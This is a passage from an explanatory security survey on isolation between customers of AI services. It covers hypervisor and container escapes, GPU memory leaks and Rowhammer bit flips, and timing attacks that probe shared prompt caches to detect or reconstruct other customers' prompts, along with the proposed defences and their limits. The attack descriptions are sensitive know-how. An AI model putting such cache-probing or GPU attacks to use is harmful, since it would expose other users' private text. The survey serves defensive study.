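A side channel can leak data even when the hypervisor and the processor enforce every access rule. In a hypervisor escape, the attacker uses a bug to leave the virtual machine and run code on the host, where those rules no longer apply. Side channels mostly let an attacker read data, slowly and imperfectly. An escape can also let the attacker alter or delete every tenant's data, so it can cause all three of Saltzer and Schroeder's violations. But an escape usually comes from an ordinary programming error that a patch can fix completely, and a proof like seL4's can rule out such errors in the code it covers.

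In March 2025 VMware's owner, Broadcom, patched three flaws in the ESXi hypervisor that attackers were already exploiting. An attacker with administrator rights inside one virtual machine could use one flaw to make the host program running that machine write outside its permitted memory. With control of that program, the attacker could use a second flaw to write into the hypervisor's kernel, which every virtual machine on the computer depends on.

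AI services often use containers instead. A container packages a program with the files it needs but shares the host's kernel, so it has a larger common mechanism than a virtual machine. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics chips. Part of the toolkit runs on the host with full privileges whenever a container starts, and it accepted settings from the container. A customer could prepare a container whose settings made the toolkit load the customer's code, and could then have taken the data and models of other AI customers on the same machine. The toolkit was also a common design, so every provider that ran a vulnerable version in the affected mode had the same flaw.

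### Graphics chips

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in AI models. They were originally designed for one user at a time, and their makers have less experience than CPU makers in isolating strangers who share a chip.

LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that the security company Trail of Bits published in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in a GPU's memory, without measuring timing. A GPU has small areas of fast working memory, and some chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear them between programs. On one AMD card, answering a single question with a seven-billion-parameter language model leaked about 181 megabytes.

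The shared memory leaked intermediate numbers, not text. But the model's weights were public, so the attacker could put the numbers through the model's final step and reconstruct the answer with high accuracy. If the model had been private, the same numbers would have leaked, but they would have been harder to turn into text. Clearing the memory between programs fixes the leak, though it takes a little time.

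Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, used an effect known as Rowhammer to corrupt data instead of reading it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, and reading one row of a chip often enough can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Those rows may belong to another user. On an NVIDIA A6000, the attack flipped up to eight bits across four sections of memory.

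SecurityWeek reports that a single flip reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, which is what random guessing would score on the test's 1,000 categories. One flip can do this much damage because, in the common 16-bit format for storing fractions, changing one bit of the exponent can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. A weight that large can dominate the rest of the calculation. Flips like these also undermine software guarantees such as the seL4 proofs, which assume that the hardware works as documented.

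NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the chip can detect and repair a flip. The Toronto group broke this defence in 2026 with a stronger attack, GPUThor. CyberInsider reports that it produces up to 23,500 times as many flips as the first attack, enough to overwhelm the correction. The attacker can crash the GPU or gain full control of the host computer. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* lists the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 workstation cards as affected.

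Large AI services mostly use server GPUs with a different kind of memory, called HBM, in which the researchers found no bit flips. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* relays a report that the attackers' method of gaining greater privileges can still work on the A100, a server GPU.

### What the defences give up

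Partitioning gives each tenant a separate part of the shared hardware. Memory addresses determine where data goes in a cache, so an operating system can keep two tenants from competing for the same part by choosing which memory each one gets. Each tenant then has a smaller cache, even when its neighbours are idle. Software can divide some branch predictors too. Yavarzadeh, Taram and colleagues split the part of Intel's predictor that handles yes-or-no branches so that nothing leaks through it between two domains. A server with dozens of tenants would need many more divisions. Cloudflare's hardware barriers have a similar limit, because the processor supports only a fixed number.

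Flushing clears the shared hardware whenever one tenant's turn ends. The next tenant starts slowly while the caches refill, and flushing can't help when two tenants use a core at the same time, as many processors allow. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023), a survey of Spectre-type attacks, concludes that flushing or partitioning some of the hidden state is generally not enough to eliminate all traces. It also covers attacks in which the kernel's own activity trains the processor's predictor to guess wrongly later. Clearing the predictor on entry to the kernel can't stop these attacks, because the training happens afterward.

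The most systematic proposal is time protection, which Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019) built into seL4. They argued that an operating system should prevent tenants from affecting each other's speed just as it prevents them from reading each other's memory. Their system partitions the large shared cache and flushes the smaller ones at every switch. It also gives each domain its own copy of the kernel, because whether shared kernel code is in the cache can also carry a signal. Flushing takes longer when a tenant has changed a lot of data, so the kernel always waits until a fixed time before starting the next tenant to keep the delay from leaking information.

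Time protection sacrifices cache space and processor time, and it prevents mutually distrustful tenants from running on one core at the same time. It depends on chip makers too, because an operating system can't flush hidden processor state without a hardware mechanism for clearing it. It also can't stop tenants on different cores from slowing each other through the connection to memory unless the hardware can divide that connection.

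A customer who rents a whole machine shares it with no other customers. Shao and colleagues put the cheapest dedicated servers at $323 a month from Amazon and $444 from Microsoft, more than ten times the cost of running the same work on a serverless platform. The difference would be smaller for a firm with a steady, heavy workload, because less of the machine would sit idle.

A dedicated machine keeps out other customers, but data can still leak between programs running on it. In November 2026 Google Cloud warned of three flaws in AMD's Turin processors that could leak data between programs inside a single virtual machine (The Hacker News, *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data*, 2026). A firm that runs its own customers' code on a rented machine has to install the patches, then stop and restart the virtual machine, even if nobody else rents the hardware.

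## What a prompt cache shared between customers reveals

AI companies also run caches, which store the calculations a model has already done on customers' text. The model replies faster to a text that is already in the cache, so if several customers share one, each can time the reply to a particular text to test whether another has recently sent it. The processor attacks needed a program running on the victim's machine, but this attack can be done from an ordinary account with the AI service.

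### Why a repeated opening saves work

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It must process every token of the prompt before it can produce the first token of its answer, a stage called prefill. At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to calculate how much weight to give each earlier token, then combines the values using those weights. The server stores the keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token.

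A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "How do you do?", where the two "do"s have different keys and values. If two prompts begin with the same page of instructions for summarizing contracts, followed by different contracts, the keys and values for the instructions are identical. The server can calculate them once and reuse them, but it can't reuse anything if the prompts differ in their first word.

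This makes long prompts much cheaper. OpenAI charges up to 95% less for input read from the cache. At its usual rates, sending the same opening ten times costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, instead of ten times as much. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million if they come from the cache.

A provider could give each customer a separate cache, but would then lose the matches between customers. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, the cache could supply 7% of the text from the same user's earlier requests and 25% from other users' requests. In another collection, the figures were 0% and 63%. Separating the caches made users of a 70-billion-parameter model wait 8% to 39% longer for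 the first word. The balance between the two kinds of reuse depends heavily on the traffic. For example, an AI agent that resends its growing conversation at every step mostly reuses its own text.

### How a fast reply gives a customer away

Suppose the two rival engineering firms now use an AI provider that keeps one cache for all its customers. One firm pastes a 3,000-word tender document (about 4,000 tokens) into a prompt and asks for advice. Its rival has the same document and wants to know whether anyone else is preparing a bid. The rival sends the document to the same model and times how long the first word of the reply takes to arrive. On the GPU used for most of the tests in *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), reusing a cached text of that length saves about 0.3 seconds. If the first word arrives that much sooner than usual, somebody has probably sent the document recently.

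The rival doesn't learn who sent the document. The match also has to start at the first token, so the test fails if the other firm's software puts unknown instructions in front of the document. Providers keep cached text for about five minutes to 24 hours. The rival's own request puts the document in the cache, so any repeat will be fast whether or not the other firm ever sent it.

A yes-or-no answer can still reveal something the rival didn't know. If the rival knows the whole text except for one figure, it can submit a version with each plausible figure and see which one gets a fast response.

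### The 2024 audit

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) checked whether commercial services had this problem. They tested 17 providers in September and October 2024, using their own accounts as both victim and attacker. The victim account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker account then sent one that matched its first 95%. They timed 250 of these matching prompts and, for comparison, 250 prompts of fresh random letters, which no cache could contain.

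Gu and colleagues compared the two groups with the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. At each cut-off time, the test takes the share of matching prompts with times below the cut-off and subtracts the same share for fresh prompts. The result is the largest difference at any cut-off. They reported caching only if chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in 100 million tests.

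The same difference is the advantage of an attacker who answers "cached" whenever a reply arrives before the cut-off. Advantage is the probability of answering "yes" when the true answer is yes, minus the probability of answering "yes" when it is no. It is zero for an attacker who guesses at random and one for an attacker who is always right.

The audit found caching at eight providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), unconnected customers shared a cache. OpenAI's shared cache served a model that converts text into numbers for uses such as search. For its chat model, OpenAI kept a separate cache for each customer organization, as described in its documentation. Anthropic did the same for its chat model. The timing difference was harder to detect for prompts shorter than about 1,000 tokens.

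The nine other providers may also have had caches. DeepSeek's replies listed the number of cached tokens, so it certainly had one, but Gu and colleagues could not detect any difference in its response times.

OpenAI had not published the basic architecture of its search model, but the researchers could also infer it from the cache. A cache can reuse the opening shared by prompts with different endings only if the model processes each token without looking at later ones, and the cache for OpenAI's model did reuse such openings.

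Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations.

### Where providers draw the line in 2026

The audit is now mainly of historical interest for the largest providers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not share caches between organizations. On its own service, Anthropic also separates caches between workspaces, the divisions a customer can set up within an organization. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, or through the version Google manages on its cloud, get separation only between organizations. Sun and Xiao add that Fireworks, one of the seven providers that shared a cache in 2024, now cites timing attacks as its reason for limiting sharing.

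These boundaries follow accounts, because a provider usually can't tell which person is behind a request. A company that runs a chatbot for thousands of people through one account puts them all, even strangers, in one trust domain, a group whose members may safely see each other's data. OpenAI lets such a company give each user a separate cache key, partly to prevent what it calls "cache-hit probing", but the company has to choose to do it.

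Resellers and relays, which pass their own customers' requests on to a provider, create the same problem. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) warn in *KeyPooling* that a relay can merge many customers into one identity before their requests reach the cache. Sun and Xiao, who worked on that study, have seen relays do this in production.

OpenAI's newer models don't cache openings shorter than 1,024 tokens, but a short private message can still be cached as the end of a longer opening. Many agents put long, publicly known instructions and tool descriptions before the user's request, so an attacker can already know most of that opening.

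### Reconstructing an unknown prompt

Finding out what a stranger wrote is much harder than testing for a known text. In principle, an attacker can guess the next token, check whether the longer text is in the cache, and repeat. But one wrong token makes every later guess fail, and one extra cached token saves very little time. Gu and colleagues tried this and could not reliably detect a single token. Song, Pang and colleagues recovered prompts token by token in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), but Gu and colleagues point out that they used a local system with no network delay, cleared the cache between measurements, and needed more than 200 measurements per token.

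Wu and colleagues' PromptPeek attack uses the order of the replies, so it doesn't need to measure small time differences. At the time, SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, processed requests with the longest cached match first by default. A correct guess matched one more token than a wrong one, so its reply came back earlier. A language model on the attacker's own computer suggested which tokens to try.

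Wu and colleagues tested the attack on the 13-billion-parameter model Llama 2, running on one GPU. These are their averages over three collections of prompts, with the share of complete recoveries calculated from their counts:

| What the attacker already knew | Full or partial recovery | Full recovery | Guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 66% | 126–212 |
| The template, but not what the user typed into it | 99% | 98% | 50–132 |
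| What the user typed and the model's answer, but not the template | 98% | 84% | 18–59 |

The headline success rates count prompts that the attack recovered only in part, which matters most when the attacker starts with no knowledge of the prompt. The attack is most dangerous to users when the attacker knows the template, because the parts left to recover are often the private ones. With one health template, the attack recovered a person's sex, age, weight and height in 60 requests.

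Most tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but rare ones raised the averages. An attacker with no background knowledge needed 4,093 guesses for "Frank", the first part of "Frankish", and an attacker with some background needed 24. These counts exclude the filler requests that the attack sends around each guess, so the total number of requests is higher.

The success rates come from tests with only one other user. In a separate test, the attack recovered nearly whole prompts with up to about 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request per second. With more users, it recovered less and less of each prompt, because the server ran out of memory and discarded cached text before the attack could finish. Wu and colleagues didn't test the attack on a public cloud service, where the attacker's guess and the victim's prompt may go to different machines. The 2026 version of SGLang that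 Sun and Xiao tested serves requests in order of arrival by default, which removes the signal that PromptPeek used.

### What a busy server hides

Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured how other people's traffic affects the timing signal. The tests ran on a live server with real users, using vLLM, another open-source program for running models. The average difference between cached and uncached response times, divided by their typical variation, was 0.78 under ordinary traffic. It fell to 0.21 when two extra programs sent requests continuously, and adding more programs made no statistically clear difference.

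Another measure is the probability that a cached reply is faster than an uncached one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was only 0.65 under ordinary traffic. It fell to 0.53 when the extra requests overlapped with about 61% of the test's running time, and was 0.57 when they overlapped with nearly all of it. The timing signal also collapsed on a system with two GPUs. Two small trials with SGLang were inconclusive.

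On these numbers, a single measurement on a busy server reveals almost nothing. But Abu Bakar does not claim that heavy traffic is a defence, and the tests timed only the attacker's guess. Two months later, Sun and Xiao showed that other requests in the queue carry a much clearer signal.

### The saving passes down the queue

A server like vLLM works in steps, each of which processes a limited number of tokens, 2,048 by default on the L40S GPU that Sun and Xiao mostly used. The server takes requests in order of arrival and starts the next step immediately if any work is waiting. If part of a request is already in the cache, the server skips that work, and the requests behind it move forward in the queue.

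If caching shortens the processing of one request, each request queued behind it finishes earlier by the full time saved, rather than a share of it. When Sun and Xiao sent a text with 1,024 cached tokens to an otherwise idle server, all 16 requests behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

An attacker can therefore send the suspected text along with some unrelated requests and measure when the unrelated ones finish. Gu and colleagues had suggested that providers could delay cached replies so that they take as long as uncached ones. That would hide how quickly the suspected text was processed, but the requests behind it would still finish early if it was cached.

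Because the server works in steps, requests that complete their prefill in the same step receive their first word together. This makes the signal easier to read, since the attacker can count steps instead of measuring milliseconds. Steps can also magnify a small saving, because a few tokens can determine whether a request fits into one step or has to wait for the next. On an idle server, a cached block of only 16 tokens made most of the requests queued behind the guess finish a whole step earlier, or about 156 milliseconds. Timing the guess itself gave the attacker an advantage of 0.07, while timing the requests behind it gave 0.987.

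To test this under load, Sun and Xiao replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud. At loads up to half the server's capacity, a single attempt had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. For the 1,024-token text, the guess's own response time gave an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19, which fits Abu Bakar's finding that this signal nearly vanishes on a busy server.

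An early run did worse on 256-token texts, with advantages between 0.50 and 0.94, because of a flaw in how the attack read the steps. Sun and Xiao fixed the flaw and settled the design before collecting more data, then repeated the experiment without changing any settings. The high figures come from the last two runs, so tuning is unlikely to explain them.

False alarms were rare, at 1 in 782 trials, but they matter if the attacker tries many unlikely texts. Allowing for statistical uncertainty in that rate, a positive result is correct at least 62% of the time when one candidate in 100 is in the cache, but that minimum falls to 14% when only one in 1,000 is. The attack therefore suits someone with good reason to suspect a particular text better than someone trying thousands.

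Learning which passage was added to a user's prompt can reveal the subject of the user's question, even if the passage itself is public. In one experiment, the victim asked questions of a system that looked up relevant passages from Wikipedia and added them to the prompt. The attacker, who knew when the victim was asking, had to identify which of four passages the system had retrieved first. The attacker chose correctly 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half load, compared with 25% for guessing.

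The attack becomes less reliable on larger or busier systems. At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. The worst results came when memory was nearly full and the server had already discarded the victim's text in 26% to 32% of trials. A provider that promises to keep cached text for a fixed time would remove this obstacle. Other set-ups gave these advantages:

| Set-up | Text length in tokens | Quarter load | Half load |
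|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, each request goes to the best-matching cache | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four servers, each request goes to the best-matching cache | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four servers, each request goes to the best-matching cache | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Two servers, routing ignores the caches | 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Four servers, routing ignores the caches | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
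| One H100, a more powerful GPU | 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Routing that ignores the caches gives some protection because it sends most requests to a server that doesn't hold the matching text. But honest customers lose their savings from caching in the same proportion, and an attacker can recover some of the lost advantage by trying every server.

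Short texts are harder to detect when each step processes more tokens. On one type of GPU with steps of 8,192 tokens, the advantage for 1,024-token texts was at most 0.45. Sun and Xiao didn't test any commercial service, and they don't know how large those services' steps are or how they route requests. Their attack on a busy server tests only for a text the attacker already has and does not reconstruct an unknown prompt.

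## What it costs to hide one customer's requests from another

A provider can defend against these timing attacks by changing which text its customers share, when it releases each reply, or what it does once it suspects an attack. Sun and Xiao sort the published defences by these choices. Under Lampson's earlier masking rule, a supervisor would control release times by slowing a service down to hide what it was doing.

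### A separate cache key for each customer

The simplest defence is salting. A server such as vLLM stores its cache in blocks of 16 tokens and finds each block by a key, a short code computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's key. To salt the cache, the server also mixes a secret value for each customer into the first key. This changes every later key, so two customers who send the same document never match each other's blocks. Each customer can still reuse their own blocks.

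*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) presents KVGov, a defence built around such a salt. Computing the salt added 1.3 microseconds per request, so almost all of the overhead comes from losing reuse between customers. Salting works only for caches that match exact text. Some services keep a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one, and a salt doesn't make two questions less similar. Those services need a separate index for each customer.

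Addagada suggests recovering most of the lost reuse by adding the salt only where customers' prompts begin to differ. On an NVIDIA A100, the first output token took 150 milliseconds for a new prompt of 2,119 tokens and 33 milliseconds when the prompt was cached. Addagada estimates that if customers shared the first 2,000 tokens, the wait would be about 41 milliseconds, which keeps 93% of the saving. With 1,500 shared tokens, it would keep 63%. Nobody has measured this directly, and vLLM only allows the salt at the start.

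Addagada's claim that an unsalted opening gives an attacker nothing, because it is the same for every customer, seems too strong. Addagada also says such openings often contain a company's own policies and tool definitions, and a rival with a leaked copy could test whether anyone is using it.

### Sharing only what looks harmless

SafeKV, the system in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, gives every new block to its creator alone and shares it only after a detector finds nothing private in it. The detector has three stages:

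- Fixed rules look for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers. They were right only 37% to 39% of the time on the test prompts.
- A small language model with a billion parameters checks what the rules miss. It scored about 97% on ordinary prompts but only about 50% on longer ones, where privacy depended on context.
- If the small model is unsure, the main model decides. With DeepSeek-R1 in that role, accuracy on the harder prompts rose above 90%.

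The detector runs in the background, so it doesn't hold up replies. In long conversations on DeepSeek-R1, giving each user a separate cache made the wait for the first word 118% longer than full sharing did. SafeKV reduced that increase to 34%. Across the tests, SafeKV processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as much text per second as separate caches did.

SafeKV reports an average defence success rate above 94%, which is the share of test periods in which the attacker couldn't reliably tell whether a sensitive text was in the cache. The detector is vulnerable to confident mistakes by the small model, because these never reach the main one. As a backstop, SafeKV compares how many customers use a block with how often they use it, and makes the block private again if the ratio looks suspicious. The paper is inconsistent about whether a high or a low ratio is the warning sign. Either way, the block becomes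 private only after some probing, which is too late if the attacker needed only one test.

### Delaying replies

A provider can also keep one cache for everyone and disguise the reply times with random delays. KVGov has an optional delay that varies by about 20 milliseconds. In Addagada's simulation, where a cached reply took 5 milliseconds and an uncached one 50, this cut one attack's success rate from 100% to below 1%. It did nothing against another attack, which the simulation assumed could check the cache without timing replies. That assumption is realistic for services that list the number of cached tokens in each reply or charge less for them, since a delay doesn't hide the count or the discount.

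*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) delays replies only when someone appears to be guessing. Yan and Zhang reason that an attacker must try many continuations of the same opening to recover unknown text. If the rival engineering firm knows all of a tender document except one figure, each guess at that figure creates a new branch under the same opening. Mirage counts these branches, and the "topology" in its "topology-aware" method is this branching pattern.

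By default, the first new branch under a sensitive opening gets a normal reply. A second one soon afterwards puts the opening into lockdown, which ends after about 138 seconds without new guesses. During lockdown, Mirage holds each reply until nearly all uncached replies of that length would have started. It delays every word of the reply by the same amount, because releasing a backlog of words in a burst would reveal the delay. The GPU does other work in the meantime.

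One published attack recovered 92.4% of its targets from an undefended 14-billion-parameter model and 0.2% with Mirage running. On an 8-billion-parameter model, replies began after 150 milliseconds for an honest first visitor, almost the same as with no defence, and after 418 milliseconds for a request made during lockdown. Mirage's advantage over separate caches was largest on a busy server. When 64 customers began their requests with the same sensitive text and together sent 16 requests a second, the typical wait was 542 milliseconds with no defence, 611 with Mirage and 1,858 with separate caches.

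Honest customers can also trigger a lockdown. Mirage delayed 93% of requests when many customers asked different questions about the same document and it kept one count for all of them. Keeping a separate count for each user eliminated these delays in a simulation, but an attacker with ten ordinary accounts would then presumably get ten undelayed guesses.

### What Sun and Xiao could still read

Sun and Xiao tested some of these defences with their own attack, which times unrelated requests queued behind the suspected text. For others, they worked out from the design what an attacker could still learn:

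| Defence | How they assessed it | What stayed readable |
|---|---|---|
| Salt for each account | Argument | Nothing between accounts |
| Delay only the reply to cached text | Tests of an ideal version | Whether the text was cached, with advantage 0.96–0.99 |
| KVGov's random delay | Noise added to recorded runs | The same, with advantage of about 0.99 at up to half load |
| KVGov's salt after a shared opening | Argument | Whether anyone used the opening |
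| SafeKV | Argument | Any text that the detector had cleared |
| CacheSolidarity | The developers' code, with a bug fixed | Whether the text was cached (0.98), and the defence's own records (0.97–0.98) |
| Mirage | Not assessed | |

KVGov's random delay fails because noise of 20 milliseconds barely obscures a signal that can be a whole processing step, or about 156 milliseconds. An attacker can also average out the noise over several requests. To cut the attacker's advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, Sun and Xiao had to delay every reply by 0.15 to 4.9 seconds on average, depending on the length of the text and the form of the attack. Few customers would accept a delay of nearly five seconds to save a fraction of a second.

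CacheSolidarity lets one customer reuse another's block once, then flags the block so that later matches stop there. The flags depend on what customers have sent, and an attacker can detect them by seeing how much of a later request the server reuses. The defence therefore adds new shared state to the cache it was meant to protect.

### Why a benefit is also a signal

Sun and Xiao also prove a limit that applies to every defence of this kind. An honest customer and an attacker can have the same sort of account, and each sees only their own reply times, bills and error messages. If another customer's cached text improves any of these for the honest customer, the attacker can look for the same improvement.

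Let *a* be the leakage that a provider allows. It is the greatest advantage that any group of ordinary accounts can have when testing whether one other account sent a particular text. Suppose that a firm sends the tender document and that *k* other accounts have already sent it. The proof compares the firm's experience with what it would have been if nobody else had the document:

1. Replace the document in one of the other accounts' requests with random text of the same length.
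2. The firm's experience can change only slightly. If it changed more, the firm could use the difference to tell whether that account had sent the document, with an advantage greater than *a*.
3. Do the same for each remaining account. The changes add up to at most *k* times *a*.
4. The firm now has nobody to share with, so its experience is what separate caches would have given it.

The firm's average gain from sharing is therefore at most *k* × *a*, multiplied by the range over which its waiting time can vary, so the firm gains nothing if the provider allows no leakage. Suppose that waits vary by at most one second, three other accounts have sent the document, and the provider allows a leakage of 0.01. The average gain is then at most 3 × 0.01 × 1 second, or 0.03 seconds. Reusing a document of about 4,000 tokens normally saves about 0.3 seconds, so the firm can get at most a tenth of that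 saving. It could get the full saving only if the provider allowed a leakage of at least 0.1.

The limit is much looser for popular text. If 100 other accounts have sent the document, the same leakage of 0.01 allows a gain of up to a full second, which is more than the total time available to save. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a real system may save less. A provider could start sharing a text only after a secret, random number of accounts have sent it, but an attacker can defeat this by sending the text from enough accounts to pass any possible threshold, then watching for when the victim uses it.

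The theorem assumes that the customer who gains stays within the provider's ordinary rate limits. Sun and Xiao leave open whether a provider could pass savings to larger customers while hiding those savings from everyone else. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can't use the victim's account and that the victim fixes the length of replies in advance. What the victim sends next can depend on the timing and length of earlier replies, but not on their content. Without these conditions, the victim's own behaviour could reveal the secret even if the caches were separate.

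Ordinary chatbot users don't behave like this, so the proof doesn't strictly cover their text. The difference probably doesn't help the provider, because it gives an attacker more to observe. The theorems also don't cover mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different parts of the network, although the attack worked on one.

Because *a* describes the worst case, a defence that leaks only on a quiet server at night still counts as leaky, although the attacker might have to wait for such a moment. A provider therefore can't use the theorem to work out how much an average customer would lose on an average day.

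### What a provider can keep at zero leakage

A provider can prevent all leakage without redoing cached work. Sun and Xiao describe a single server that runs alongside a simulated copy of its own scheduler. The copy treats every match with another customer's text as a miss and calculates when each reply would have been ready. The real server skips the cached work, waits, and releases the reply at the time set by the copy. Customers see exactly what they would see with separate caches. The provider could leave the saved GPU time idle to save electricity, or use it for its own work if that work never delays a reply.

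The provider knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken, so to be safe it has to stretch every step that could contain a match to the longest plausible time, even if the step contains none. On a server busy with new prompts, this padding adds up over time, even if matches are rare. Sun and Xiao estimate that it would use up the time saved by one 1,024-token match within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how accurately the provider can predict its step times. If matches were frequent, there would be less padding per match.

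Real hardware makes precise timing difficult. In a small test, Sun and Xiao released results at fixed deadlines. With no safety margin, an attacker had an advantage of 0.98, because a match left the GPU idle and it ran faster afterwards. A 5% margin hid the difference in one run. In a repeat with slightly different settings, some margins between 3% and 7% still leaked, because the release timer overran by an amount that varied by about 10 microseconds depending on how long the GPU had been idle. The proof also assumes that a request's output never depends on which other requests the GPU is processing, which the current version of vLLM can't guarantee.

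Less strict schedules can leave customers worse off than salting. Predictive mitigation, an older technique, releases replies at predicted times and switches to a slower schedule after each wrong prediction. Sun and Xiao applied its most conservative setting to recorded runs, and it kept the advantage below 0.1 for texts of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. But replies that used the shared cache arrived 10 to 12 milliseconds later than they would have with separate caches.

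### Whether Mirage is an exception

Yan and Zhang call Mirage a provable defence that keeps the performance gains of sharing. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two results concern different attackers. Mirage's guarantee applies to an attacker who tries to reconstruct unknown text over many guesses. It covers the timing of each guess's own reply, and only once the opening is in lockdown. It also assumes that delayed cached replies and ordinary uncached ones look nearly the same. In one test, the attacker's remaining advantage was about 0.06.

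Sun and Xiao's attacker already has the text and wants to know whether someone else has sent it. That takes one guess, and by default Mirage doesn't delay the first one. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that Mirage doesn't hide everything these early guesses reveal. A provider can set it to delay the first guess too, but as the theorem predicts, the added privacy slows honest users. One who sends a sensitive text then waits 417 milliseconds instead of 150.

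Even that stricter setting probably wouldn't stop the queue attack. Mirage lets the GPU move on to the next request immediately, so when one request matches the cache, the requests behind it still start sooner. Those requests can contain new text that doesn't begin with a protected opening, so Mirage would have no reason to delay them. It does shuffle the order of replies during a lockdown, but only among requests that share the locked opening. This is an inference from the two designs, and nobody appears to have tried the attack on Mirage. Until someone does, it is safest to assume that Mirage's claim to be as secure as separate caches covers only prompt reconstruction.

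### Many customers behind one account

Salting by account avoids these problems only if each account belongs to people who trust each other. Resellers break that condition when they merge many customers into one account.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. In late 2025, Fahey sent random text from one account and looked for it from another. Three providers (OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks) kept the accounts apart when Fahey used them directly. Through OpenRouter, Groq reported a match every time, and reply times at Fireworks clearly showed sharing. OpenAI reported matches in only 4.8% of the tests, below Fahey's 50% threshold for detection, but long random texts don't match by chance, so even a few matches mean some sharing took place. Fahey found no sharing when each customer supplied their own key from the provider.

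*KeyPooling* shows that the problem is much wider than one company. The paper examined five open-source programs for relaying requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. By default, none gave each customer a separate identity with the provider, and all five let customers who shared an identity detect each other's cached text. On OpenRouter, 12 of the 28 models and routes tested had the same fault, and those 12 carried about a third of the eligible traffic. The tests relied mainly on the count of cached tokens in each reply, so an attacker didn't need to measure response times. On one live route, the researchers recovered a 16-bit secret they had planted.

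A reseller often can't separate its customers by opening more accounts. Anthropic allows only 100 workspaces per organization, so a reseller with 101 customers has to put at least two of them in the same workspace. OpenAI doesn't let a customer simply buy more organizations. Fahey describes OpenAI's per-user cache key as a hint about which server should handle the request, which makes cache matches between users less likely but still possible.

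Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each trust domain. Only the reseller knows which of its customers are unrelated, so it should attach an isolation key to each request, and the provider should use that key as the salt. vLLM already accepts a salt with every request. The reseller has to derive the key from the customer's verified identity, and every program on the way to the model has to pass it on, including those on any backup route for failed requests. In one of the *KeyPooling* tests, a second relay overwrote the identity that the first had added, and the leak returned.

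The cost can be small if customers share mainly public instructions. *KeyPooling* estimated that the bill for 5,713 replayed requests would rise by 1.7% to 2.5% if customers shared only the public openings. A firm can also choose how finely to divide its own users. The engineering firm might give all its staff one key so that they can reuse each other's tender documents, or give each project its own key if some staff shouldn't know what others are bidding for.

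## Batching, expert routing and answers delivered to the wrong customer

Separate cache keys stop a server from matching one customer's text with another's, but the customers' requests still go through the model together. The GPUs have to read almost all of the model's weights from memory to produce one token, and a 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format has 140 gigabytes of weights. Reading them takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single request, so the server runs requests in batches, with one pass per batch. A pass for a whole batch takes little longer than a pass for one request.

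The model represents each token in the batch as a row of numbers. It multiplies every row by the same weights and combines information only from earlier tokens in the same request. Each customer's answer should therefore be independent of the others, but rounding can break this independence in any model, and in some models one request's tokens can also take up space that another's need.

### How the size of a batch changes an answer

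Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, gives an extreme example. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

Language models give varying answers even when the random choice of words is switched off, mainly because the load on the server varies and the size of the batch varies with it. Many engineers had assumed that the cause was the GPU's parallel parts finishing in an unpredictable order, which might change the sums each time. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, rejected this explanation in September 2025. In the passages that Willison (2025) quotes, the lab points out that a typical pass through a language model usually contains no additions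 whose order depends on which part finishes first.

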